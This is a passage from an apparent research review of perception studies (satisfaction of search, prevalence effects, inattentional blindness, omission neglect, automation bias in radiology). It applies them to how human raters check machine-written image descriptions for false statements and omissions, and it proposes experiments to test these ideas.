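The prediction is uncertain, however. A toaster belongs in a kitchen much as Moses belongs in the Bible, so a rater might accept a description that mentions a toaster the picture doesn't show, but object if it mentioned a giraffe. Checking that an object is absent can also take longer than checking a colour. A rater can see at a glance that the kettle is blue, but may have to search the whole worktop to be sure there is no toaster, and might give up early. The Moses illusion also depends on what people retrieve from memory, while a rater can look at the picture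 again.

Rajsic and colleagues' letter experiments allow a crude comparison. Students in the first experiment wrongly said yes about 5% of the time when the p was on a circle of the wrong colour, and other students in the fourth did so about 5% of the time when there was no p. These similar rates don't support the prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the two groups answered different questions and letters have none of the associations that make a toaster plausible in a kitchen.

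The wording of a claim may matter as much as the kind of error. Erickson and Mattson roughly halved the illusion when they moved "Moses" to the front of the sentence and also switched to true/false answers. By analogy, raters should notice a false colour more often in "the kettle is red" than in "the red kettle is boiling", where the colour is only background to a claim about boiling. An experiment could test both predictions by showing raters the same photographs with descriptions that mention false attributes and absent objects, either as the main point of a sentence or in passing.

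## Why do checkers stop looking before they have found every error?

Checking a description's claims first would do little harm if the rater then kept looking at the picture. Radiologists have long been concerned with how long people keep looking, because an X-ray can show more than one abnormality, and a radiologist who has found one is more likely to miss another. They call this satisfaction of search. Psychologists who study it outside medicine often say "subsequent search misses" instead, because that name doesn't assume a cause. The experiments below used medical images, luggage, letters or hidden faces, and none involved a caption.

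### From a suspicion to an experiment

The older name, "satisfaction of search", comes from an explanation proposed by Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967: a radiologist who finds one abnormality feels satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops looking too soon. Stopping there would make sense if the radiologist only had to separate abnormal images from normal ones, since one abnormality is enough to classify an image. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the later research in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* and note that nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years.

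In 1990, Berbaum and colleagues tested this with a method that later studies followed. They took chest radiographs that already showed an abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. Radiologists were worse at detecting the original abnormality in the copies. The original abnormality can't simply have been too faint to see, because they detected it at a fairly high rate when it was the only one.

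*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's next experiments, which counted against early stopping. In 1991, radiologists spent as long on a radiograph with the added nodule as on one without it. In 1998, eye tracking showed that they also looked at the original abnormality for just as long, whether or not the nodule had been added.

In 2013, however, Berbaum's group looked at how readers divided their time on CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sectional images of the body, called slices. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on all the others, which made up most of the scan. Total reading time did not differ reliably. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

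### Why would one find cost the next?

Other evidence also links early stopping to missed targets. In laboratory searches that Adamo and colleagues review, people who gave up sooner after finding a first target missed more second ones, even after allowing for how well they sustained attention in a separate task. People who expected a second target searched for longer. But few people stop immediately after finding the first target, and stopping can't explain a miss when the person looked straight at the target. Such misses are common. In one study of chest radiographs, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In searches of simple letter displays, people had looked at about half of the second targets they missed.

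Another possibility is that the first find shifts the search template toward similar targets, so that a radiologist who has just found an obvious fracture keeps looking for obvious fractures. Researchers tested this with a simulated baggage search in which nearly 100 different items could be targets. People missed fewer second items when the two shared a colour or category, and fewest when they were identical. Even with identical items, finding the first made people somewhat more likely to miss the second, so this shift can't be the whole cause.

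Finding one target may also use up attention and working memory, the small short-term store for what a person is currently thinking about. For roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after looking at one target, people are prone to miss another even if they look at it. They miss fewer second targets if the first disappears from the screen once found. Clutter that wouldn't make people miss a lone target also makes them miss a second one, as if they had less attention left for it.

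Adamo and colleagues proposed the attentional template theory to explain these findings. Before searchers find a first target, their idea of what they are looking for can stay in long-term memory, where it takes up little capacity. The first target they find then becomes a template in working memory, which directs attention towards similar things and leaves less capacity for recognising anything else. Once the template fades from working memory, attention no longer favours similar things. On this account, people who search for longer find more second targets because the template has had time to fade. Adamo and colleagues called the theory largely untested.

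In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested part of the theory, the prediction that people find a second lesion more often when it matches the first. They asked 34 people with breast-imaging experience and 42 students to search simulated mammograms for up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Students found 36.7% of second lesions that matched the first and 18.9% of those that didn't, as predicted. Experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%, so similarity made no difference to how many they found, although both groups found matching lesions faster. The matching lesions were identical copies, which should have made an effect of similarity most likely to appear. Experienced readers also did no better overall than students, so the simulated images may not have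 let them use what they know about real ones.

### Faces in the forest

Hollingworth and colleagues wanted a task that anyone could do, but with images as murky as medical ones. They hid faint, semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, and told participants that each scene contained zero, one or two faces. Some faces were harder to find because they blended into the background more. Participants clicked on each face they found, reported whether it looked happy or angry, and clicked on a cross when they thought they had found them all. They had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

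Each scene with an easy and a hard face also had two other versions, each with one of the faces removed. Different participants saw different versions, so the researchers could compare detection rates for the same hard face in the same place, with and without an easy face elsewhere in the scene. Sixty people from an online recruitment site completed 60 scenes each, and 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna completed 30.

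| | 60 lay participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Hard faces found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard faces found beside an easy one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up when they missed a lone hard face | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up when they found the easy face but missed the hard one | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

Both groups found fewer hard faces when the scene also contained an easy one, and they stopped searching sooner once they had found it. The lay participants found 95% of the easy faces either way, in about three seconds on average.

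The radiologists' results are less certain. The researchers calculated that the experiment needed about 40 participants to detect the effect reliably. A programming error also added the time the radiologists spent reporting the easy face to their search times. Without that extra time, they probably searched for about 17.5 seconds, which would make the difference larger.

The lay group's times suggest why some earlier studies found no early stopping. The 12.8-second figure excludes the time participants spent answering questions about the easy face. With that time included, they spent 16.9 seconds both on scenes where they found only the easy face and on scenes where they missed a lone hard one. Anyone timing whole trials, as Berbaum's group did in 1991, would have seen no difference.

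Hollingworth and colleagues tested whether people who stopped searching early also missed more. In scenes that contained only an easy face, they measured how long each lay participant kept searching after finding it, which ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Participants who kept searching longer found more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and the presence of an easy face lowered their detection rate by less (r = −0.32).

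A correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people in the size of the effect. The true relationship may be stronger, because measuring each person's effect from just 12 scenes of each kind makes it noisy. But a correlation can't show that making people search for longer would help them, and the researchers don't rule out the other explanations.

Stopping early may also have been fairly sensible. Each lay participant saw 60 scenes. A hard face was present in 12 of the 36 scenes with an easy face (one in three) and 12 of the 24 without one (one in two), so there was less reason to keep looking after finding an easy face. Nobody told participants these proportions, but they could have learned them during the task. Hollingworth and colleagues list the small number of two-face scenes among the features that may have encouraged early stopping.

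Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, compares deciding when to stop searching to picking berries. A picker does best by leaving a bush when it starts to yield fewer berries per minute than the field's average. When there are only a few targets, the decision depends on how quickly the searcher expects to find more. Raters paid per description have a similar reason to move on, since the last few omissions may take longer to find than the next description takes to check.

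### How much of the effect is arithmetic?

Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) argue in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that the usual calculation exaggerates satisfaction of search and can make it appear where none exists. Researchers usually take the trials on which people found the easy target first, calculate how often they then found the hard one, and compare that with the detection rate for a hard target shown alone.

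The comparison is unfair because it leaves out trials on which people found the hard target first. The hard target tends to be easiest to find on those trials, either because of the display or because the person happened to be alert. The figure for lone hard targets includes all the trials that were easy for these reasons.

In Becker and colleagues' example, people find 65% of hard targets and 90% of easy ones, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. In 100 trials with both targets, they should find both on 58.5 trials and only the easy one on 31.5. If they find the easy one first on 80% of the trials where they find both, that makes 46.8 trials. The usual calculation divides those 46.8 trials by all 78.3 in which the easy target was found first or alone, which gives a detection rate for the hard target of just under 60%. The rate seems to have fallen by about five points, although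 nothing has interfered with the search.

Becker and colleagues correct for this by calculating what the usual method would give if there were no real effect. Let $P(H)$ be the detection rate for a lone hard target, and let $q$ be the share of trials with both targets found on which the easy one came first. If people find the easy target with probability $P(E)$, they should find it first and then the hard one on a proportion $P(E)\,P(H)\,q$ of trials, and find only the easy one on $P(E)\,(1-P(H))$. Dividing the first by the sum of the two cancels $P(E)$ and leaves

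$$P_{\text{expected}}=\frac{P(H)\,q}{P(H)\,q+1-P(H)}$$

For the lay participants in the forest experiment, $P(H)$ is 0.583. They found both faces with the easy one first on 41.1% of two-face trials, and with the hard one first on 5.6%, so $q$ is 41.1/46.7, or 0.88. This gives

$$P_{\text{expected}}=\frac{0.583\times0.88}{0.583\times0.88+0.417}\approx0.55$$

Hollingworth and colleagues report an expected rate of 55.4% and an observed rate of 46.2%. The usual comparison would have set the observed rate against 58.3%, a difference of about 12 points, of which about three come from the method and nine from a real effect. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4%. The detection rates in the table above don't need this correction because they count every hard face that people found, regardless of order.

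Other results have held up less well. Becker and colleagues applied their correction to two of their own experiments, in which a total of 59 students searched for letters. The usual method showed satisfaction of search in both, but the effect disappeared after the correction. In a published data set with a larger initial effect, the correction reduced the effect by about half. Becker and colleagues also point to a radiology study in which the effect was significant only when the analysis left out cases where the reader hadn't reported the added abnormality. Most papers don't give enough detail for anyone to apply the correction, so it is unclear how many other findings would hold up.

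The simulated mammogram study has a related problem. Adamo and colleagues found that detection fell from 52.2% for single lesions to 29.6% for second ones. They tried to avoid the bias by comparing each second lesion with the same lesion on its own in a matching image. Becker and colleagues had tested this kind of matching on earlier data and found that it removed little of the bias, because the same target in the same display can be easy to find on one trial and hard on another. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than 22.6 percentage points.

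### When errors become rare

Satisfaction of search is about what people have already found in the same image, but how often they find anything at all also matters. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, somewhat like an X-ray of a suitcase. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the prevalence effect.

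*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes the idea that people who rarely find a target miss more targets because they lower their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up, and so inspect less of each display. People also become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Wolfe notes that false alarms fall as misses rise, as expected if people were demanding stronger evidence.

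Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that they catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. But in later experiments that allowed corrections, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

The effect seems to occur in hospitals too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers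 that the service had missed.

This comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But if that changed their motivation, they would probably have taken more care with patients they thought were real.

Given the prevalence effect, raters should miss a larger share of false statements as models improve and such statements become rarer. They may stop looking sooner and accept doubtful claims more readily.

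It is less clear what the effect predicts for omissions, which outnumber false statements in the few available counts. But raters' expectations may depend on how many omissions they notice, and nobody tells them about the ones they miss. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* points out that people searching outside the laboratory get almost no feedback about misses. Raters who overlook most omissions could therefore come to believe there are few and search less.

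Some kinds of omission can also be rare even if omissions overall are common. A rater may see a missing background detail every day but an unmentioned smoking pan only once a year. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 forbidden items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

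Rare targets are especially easy to miss when people have only a loose idea of what they are looking for. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects. Raters have a specific target when they check a detail stated in the text, such as whether the kettle is red. When they check for omissions, they are looking for anything important that the text leaves out, which is a looser target than any category in the experiment.

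Rare targets don't always make people less thorough. In *No stone unturned*, participants had to reveal the sides of cubes to find the target, and they revealed about as much of each display whether targets were rare or common. The displays had at most eight cubes, so this may not apply to a crowded photograph.

### From hidden faces to missing facts

Noticing a false statement is a lot like finding a first target, because the rater was looking for an error and now has one to report. Confirming a true claim is less like finding a target. When the rater finds the blue kettle that the description mentions, it might occupy working memory much as a hidden face does. But a true claim isn't an error, so in these experiments it would be closer to one of the items that people inspect and reject. People reject such items in every search, even those with a single target, so the experiments can't show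 whether rejecting them makes people stop sooner.

Berbaum's method of comparing matched images could test both readings. Raters would see the same photograph of a kitchen with a blue kettle, paired with one of three descriptions: one that wrongly calls the kettle red, one that correctly calls it blue, and one that doesn't mention it. The descriptions would otherwise be identical, and all three would omit the smoking pan. The researchers would count the omissions raters reported, excluding the kettle.

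If noticing a false statement has the same effect as finding a first target, raters should report fewer omissions with the red kettle than with the blue one. If confirming a claim also has that effect, they should report fewer with the blue kettle than with no kettle. One extra claim may have too small an effect to measure. Adding ten true claims would be a stronger test, but raters checking a longer text also look at more of the picture, which could help them find omissions. In either test, the count should include omissions that raters noticed before they checked the kettle, to avoid the bias that Becker and colleagues identified.

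Noticing the false kettle could instead lead raters to search for longer and report more omissions, if they take one error as a sign of others. In the forest experiment, an easy face made it less likely that there was a hard one, but a model that got the kettle wrong may also have done badly on the rest of the kitchen.

If raters do report fewer omissions after finding a false statement, their viewing times and the errors they miss could show why. Early stopping predicts that they will spend less time looking at the picture, not counting the time they take to mark the error. A retuned template predicts that raters who have found a wrong colour will find another wrong colour more easily than a missing object. If marking the error uses up attention, raters should miss most just after marking it. The prevalence effect predicts that raters will find fewer errors of any kind after a long run of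 nearly perfect descriptions, whatever the current description says.

Omissions are already hard to find, and satisfaction of search may also add little to that difficulty. In the experiments in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, people missed more targets when they knew only the category to look for, but finding one target didn't make them worse at finding another. Raters might likewise miss many omissions because they don't know what to look for, whether or not they have already found a false statement.

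Unlike the forest scenes, a description also gives raters a reason to keep looking after they find one error, because a rater who has marked the kettle as wrong still has nine claims to check. The description doesn't list what it omits, so raters who stop early should miss more omissions than false statements.

Whether checkers stop early probably also depends on the task. Raters who only choose the better of two descriptions may feel that one clear mistake settles the question, much as Tuddenham and Smith suggested a radiologist might feel after finding one abnormality. Raters who correct a draft can't stop there, because they have to fix the other errors too.

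## Why do people fail to notice what the text does not mention?

A rater who keeps looking at a photograph can still miss something in plain view. One version of this failure is inattentional blindness, in which people don't notice a visible but unexpected item because their attention is on something else. The experiments that established it used flashed shapes, videos and medical scans, and none involved checking a caption.

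### What people miss while doing something else

Mack and Rock, who coined the term "inattentional blindness", had people judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After a few trials, another object appeared with the cross, and the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything else. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that 25% to 75% of people typically miss the extra object.

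People also miss things that stay in view for longer. Simons and Chabris (1999) asked viewers to count the passes made by players in white shirts in a video of a ball game. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half of the viewers didn't report it. In a later study, 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers carrying out a simulated traffic stop failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard.

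What people notice depends partly on what they are attending to. In a study by Most and colleagues, people tracked black shapes moving around a screen and ignored white ones, or the reverse. People tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and people tracking white shapes showed the opposite pattern. By analogy, a rater who has just read about a kettle, some cups and a table might easily overlook smoke, which resembles none of them.

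More recent results weaken that analogy. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people tracked either black or white squares. About 29% missed an unexpected shape in the colour they were tracking, and 87% missed one in the other colour. But they also had to ignore the squares in that other colour. In the next experiment, everyone tracked white squares, and about 29% again missed the unexpected shape, even though it was orange or green and resembled neither set.

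Those bright colours were easy to see, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that people are more likely to miss an object that looks like something they are ignoring than one that is merely unlike what they are looking for. A description gives raters things to look for but nothing to ignore, so the black-and-white experiments probably exaggerate how likely a caption is to make raters miss a smoking pan.

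### Gorillas and tumours in medical scans

Raters usually have a still image and can look wherever they like, so radiologists are a better comparison than people watching a ball game. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists and all 25 participants without medical training failed to report it.

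Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

Radiologists do not expect to see a gorilla in a lung scan, so *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested them with abnormalities they would want to report. The researchers asked 50 radiologists to click on every lung nodule in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes, neither of which the instructions mentioned. When the researchers then asked about signs of each, 33 of the 50 had missed the mass and 15 had missed the lymph nodes. Radiologists who had more experience or found more of the nodules were no more likely to notice the mass.

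Another 30 radiologists looked at the same scan and ticked the abnormalities they saw on a list that included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either one for a normal scan, so the list didn't simply encourage people to say yes.

Naming the abnormalities probably helped a lot, but the studies also differed in other ways. The second group didn't have to find and click on each of the scan's 11 nodules. They also saw only two scans, while the first group had already searched several scans for nodules alone.

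The gaze data from the first group are less clear than those from the gorilla study. Radiologists who found the breast mass looked at it longer than those who missed it, but Williams and colleagues considered the evidence too weak for a firm conclusion. They also couldn't establish whether finding the mass was related to how long radiologists spent on the scan or how much of it they examined.

Location may have mattered more. The mass lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes lay inside it, where radiologists were already looking for nodules. This fits the prediction from gaze research that raters will miss more omissions when the omitted objects are far from the ones a description names.

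Hults and colleagues question whether the breast scan measured inattentional blindness. A radiologist who noticed one of the two unexpected abnormalities might have started looking for others. Radiologists also know that they should report important findings whatever the reason for a scan, so some may have been watching for them throughout.

Another study in their review suggests that directing attention to one part of an image doesn't always make people overlook the rest. The researchers told radiologists that a set of abdominal scans came from liver donors or from kidney donors. On average, the radiologists found 44% of the abnormalities in these two organs, with no significant difference between the organ mentioned and the other one. However, the groups were small, and seeing several abnormal scans may have taught the radiologists to look at both organs.

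### When guidance hides other things

The augmented reality displays that some surgeons use are a closer parallel to text that tells people where to look. These displays draw the outlines of internal structures over the camera view. In a 2013 study by Dixon and colleagues, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver, which also contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. The outlines helped people steer more accurately, but only one of the 15 people who had them noticed at least one of the two problems, compared with 12 of the 17 people with an ordinary display.

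In a similar experiment, nine out of ten people without image guidance noticed a surgical clip. Four other groups of ten each used a different kind of guidance, and no more than four people in any of these groups noticed it.

A larger study with 73 surgeons and residents found no such effect. They watched a video of an operation, with or without an overlay, and about a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture whichever version they saw. But only 8% of those asked to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched. Counting made little difference for a suture in the centre of the picture, which about 90% noticed either way.

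The researchers suggest that the displays in the earlier studies took more effort to use, which left people with less attention for anything else. If so, people should miss the most when a description's claims are laborious to check. For example, they should notice less of a kitchen when counting cups than when confirming that there is a table, especially near the edges of the photograph.

### Did they see nothing at all?

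The wording of a question can change how many people seem to have noticed something. When Dixon and colleagues asked whether people had seen anything unusual, four of the 32 said yes. When asked directly about the screw and the optic nerve, 13 reported at least one. Some of the extra reports could have been guesses, but some people may have seen a problem and not thought to mention it.

Nartker and colleagues tested this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, they repeated Mack and Rock's cross task with a red line as the unexpected object. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. If these people had seen nothing, about half should have chosen the correct side, but 63.6% were right.

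If some of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, roughly 27% knew, since 27% plus half of the remaining 73% is about 63.5%. Nartker and colleagues would object to dividing people this way, because they think perception comes in degrees. When a later experiment repeated the question, even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

The researchers also asked whether people were reluctant to say that they had noticed something. To measure this, they showed some people no extra object and asked the same question. In the experiment with orange and green shapes, 71% of those who saw a shape said yes, as did about 7% of those who saw none. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell the two situations apart, $d'$, from their reluctance to say yes, $c$:

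$$d'=z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the proportion who correctly said yes, $F$ is the proportion who wrongly said yes, and $z$ converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Using the researchers' slightly adjusted value of 0.073 for $F$,

$$d'\approx0.55-(-1.45)=2.0, \qquad c\approx-\frac{0.55-1.45}{2}=0.45$$

A positive $c$ means that people leaned towards saying no. With the same $d'$ and no leaning, they would have missed about 16% of the shapes instead of 29%, but they would also have reported a shape about 16% of the time when there wasn't one. So perhaps half of the apparent blindness in this experiment came from caution about saying yes.

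People often retained very little about shapes they denied noticing. In the same experiment, $d'$ was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, which correspond to about 52% and 55% correct for people with no preference between the two answers. They couldn't reliably say which side of the screen the object had been on. Each person saw only one unexpected object, so these are group results and don't show that every individual retained something.

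It is also unclear whether the extra correct answers come from information that people used without being aware of it or from a faint awareness, which Nartker and colleagues think is more likely. An earlier review of research on this question found small samples and signs that journals favoured positive results. The new experiments are much larger, and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

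In caption checking, "I didn't notice anything" no longer shows that a person saw nothing. A rater who leaves the omissions box empty may have had a vague impression of something grey above the stove but not trusted it enough to write it down. Unlike people who saw a flashed line, the rater can look again, so even a vague impression could be useful if something prompts the rater to do so.

### Expecting an omission without knowing what it is

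Raters who miss an omission after being told to look for omissions aren't showing inattentional blindness as Hults and colleagues define it, because they know that something may be missing. They are dividing their attention between the claims in the text and whatever else the image might show.

Tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that these tests predict who notices an entirely unexpected object. If finding omissions depends on dividing attention, choosing or training raters carefully might help them find more, even if it wouldn't help them notice unexpected objects.

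Radiologists face a similar task when they watch for incidental findings, which are potentially important abnormalities other than the one they are mainly looking for. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to detect these findings and may have particular search strategies for them. A rater looking at a photo of a kitchen usually lacks such training and doesn't have a comparable idea of what there might be to find.

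People can look for a kind of thing and still miss a particular example of it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten percent failed to report a child running towards the road, and over half missed an adult or a child standing close to it. Participants had little time, but they were supposed to be looking for hazards.

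*How did I miss that?* describes a more controlled version of this problem, called mixed hybrid search. People memorised three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and three broad categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. They then searched displays of up to 16 photographed objects for any of these targets. Twelve people took part in each of three experiments. In the first, they had to sort objects into targets and non-targets without a mistake before they began searching.

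| How common the two kinds of target were | Specific objects missed | Category members missed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common, first experiment | 9% | 27% |
| Equally common, second experiment | 9% | 23% |
| One target in five from a category | 5% | 37.5% |
| Four targets in five from a category | 17% | 14% |
| One in five from a category, with up to two targets per display | 3.6% | 36.6% |

The last row covers displays with a single target. People missed many category members in these displays even though they knew which categories to look for. The difference disappeared when category members made up most of the targets, so frequent practice can offset the disadvantage of a loosely specified target.

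People find specific objects quickly, so the researchers suspected that searchers might learn to give up on a display before checking each item against the broader categories. In line with this, people in the first experiment gave up on displays with no target slightly sooner when looking for both kinds of target than when looking for six categories.

A rater who checks claims and looks for omissions at the same time might make the same mistake. The rater can quickly answer a question like "Is the kettle red?" and may feel ready to move on after ten of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the rater follows the text and checks claims one by one, while people in the experiment looked for all six targets at once.

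The third experiment also included displays with two targets. Finding a specific object didn't make people miss more category members, so there was no satisfaction of search. Finding one category member seemed to help people find another. They found both 57% of the time, compared with the 42% or so expected from their performance with single targets. The researchers suggest that the first find reminded people to look for the second. But people may also have been more alert on some trials, and each person saw only about 18 displays of this kind. If reminders work, noticing one omission could lead a rater to notice others.

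### Noticing that something is absent

The smoke from the pan is there in the photograph, but its absence from the text leaves nothing to see.

People find it harder to learn from the absence of a feature than from its presence. In an invented example, someone sees pairs of letter strings and has to work out why one string in each pair is "good". The rule is fairly easy to find if the good string is always the one with a T, and harder to find if it is always the one without, even though the pairs carry the same information in both cases. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and Newman, Wolff and Hearst demonstrated it in adults in 1980.

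The effect concerns rule learning, so applying it to raters takes some guesswork. It suggests that a rater who reads the text first will have trouble noticing omissions, because no word in the text draws attention to them. A rater who has already noted "smoking pan" from the image can look for it in the text. Even then, if the description is long, the rater may assume that the smoke was mentioned somewhere.

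Some descriptions fail to mention that something is missing from the scene. A blind person about to use a staircase would want to know that it has no handrail, but a rater would have to notice that the handrail is missing and then that the text doesn't say so. This suggests that raters should find this omission harder to catch than a failure to mention a smoking pan.

People can also judge a description's completeness by what it contains. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues studied a similar habit called omission neglect, in which people tend to form opinions about products and other things from the information they have, without allowing enough for what they haven't been told. For example, a camera with a good lens and a long battery life sounds good even if the advertisement leaves out the price and the weight.

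A kitchen description with eight accurate details could seem thorough for the same reason. Omission neglect would then affect a rater's score even if it had no effect on where the rater looked. If so, completeness scores should partly reflect how accurate and detailed the claims are, regardless of what the text leaves out.

The analogy with products is limited because the rater can check the photograph for missing details, whereas someone reading an advertisement can't find the camera's weight if the page omits it. Comparing two descriptions might also help the rater notice that one mentions smoke and the other doesn't. If both leave it out, the comparison gives no clue.

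### Three ways to miss the smoking pan

A rater who doesn't report the smoking pan may not have looked at it, may not have registered it, or may not have thought it worth reporting. The same three explanations are possible for the caption writers who left objects out. A rater who looked at the pan may not have noticed the smoke, or may have noticed it but not realized that the text doesn't mention it.

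Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, make a similar distinction for radiologists. They define a perceptual error as failing to detect an abnormality, either by not looking at it or by not registering it, and a cognitive error as detecting it but misjudging what it means. They report that cognitive errors account for up to 74% of diagnostic mistakes in some kinds of imaging, while Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of delayed diagnoses that attributed about 42% of errors to missing the finding. The proportions vary with the kind of image and how researchers collect the cases, so we can't infer much about raters from either figure.

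An experiment could distinguish the three failures by tracking raters' eyes as they check the description against the photograph. The researchers would then hide the photograph and ask whether the pan on the stove was smoking. Some raters would have seen a version without smoke, to measure how often people say yes when the pan wasn't smoking. Finally, the researchers would show the photograph again, point out the pan and ask whether the description should have mentioned it.

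| What went wrong | Gaze during the check | Answer with the photograph hidden | Answer after seeing the pan again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater didn't look | Never near the stove | Mostly a guess | Should have mentioned it |
| The rater looked but didn't register the smoke | On or near the pan | Little better than a guess | Should have mentioned it |
| The rater saw the smoke but didn't notice that the text left it out | On or near the pan | Usually right | Should have mentioned it |
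| The rater didn't think it worth reporting | On or near the pan | Usually right | Didn't need to mention it |

These patterns would be clearer for groups than for individuals. A single rater can guess correctly, and someone who never looked directly at the stove may still have seen thick smoke in their peripheral vision. Hindsight could also bias the last column, because a rater who has just answered a question about smoke may then decide that it was important. Asking other raters to list what matters in the photograph before they read any description would give a fairer standard.

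The results would also depend on what the raters believed the description was for. A rater who thinks it is for an estate agent's listing may see the smoke and reasonably leave it out, because the buyer is interested in the kitchen and the pan will be gone by the viewing. If the description was actually for a blind person about to walk in, that rater would have left out the most important fact despite having noticed it.

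## What happens when radiologists read an image alongside a machine's findings?

Radiologists increasingly read scans with a computer's findings already on the screen. The computer may draw marks on the image, give a score or write a draft report, and the radiologist has to remove what is wrong and add what is missing. This is one of the closest tasks to correcting a machine-written image description that researchers have studied in experiments, although none of the studies below used captions.

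The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, including when it reports nothing. If a machine reports an abnormality that isn't there, the radiologist knows where to look to check it, as with a false statement in a description. Missing a real abnormality is like leaving something out of a description, and nothing on the screen leads the radiologist to it. Researchers often combine both kinds of error in a single accuracy score, which can hide a problem with either.

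### Correcting a prefilled report

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of eight people reporting on chest X-rays. Four were novices (two medical students and two junior residents) and four were residents with more training. Each read the same 35 X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed a report in their own words. In the second, they filled in a form that listed findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around each lung. In the third, they corrected the same form after an AI model had filled it in.

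| | Free text | Blank form | AI-prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Saccades on the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Findings missed, all readers | 137 | 107 | 89 |
| False findings, all readers | 371 | 451 | 311 |

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Khoobi and colleagues used a weighted version,

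$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often the reader chose grade $i$ when the experts chose grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Calling a severe finding absent therefore costs much more than calling it moderate.

With the prefilled form, readers looked at the X-rays less than with free text and agreed with the experts more. But the form itself, rather than the prefilling, may explain most of the change in looking, because none of the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the blank and prefilled versions. The novices also changed far more than the others. Their total fixation time per X-ray was 28.4 seconds with free text, 16.5 with the blank form and 8.8 with the prefilled one, while the more experienced residents' totals were 8.1, 6.1 and 6.5. Everyone used the three methods in the same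 order, so practice may account for some of these differences.

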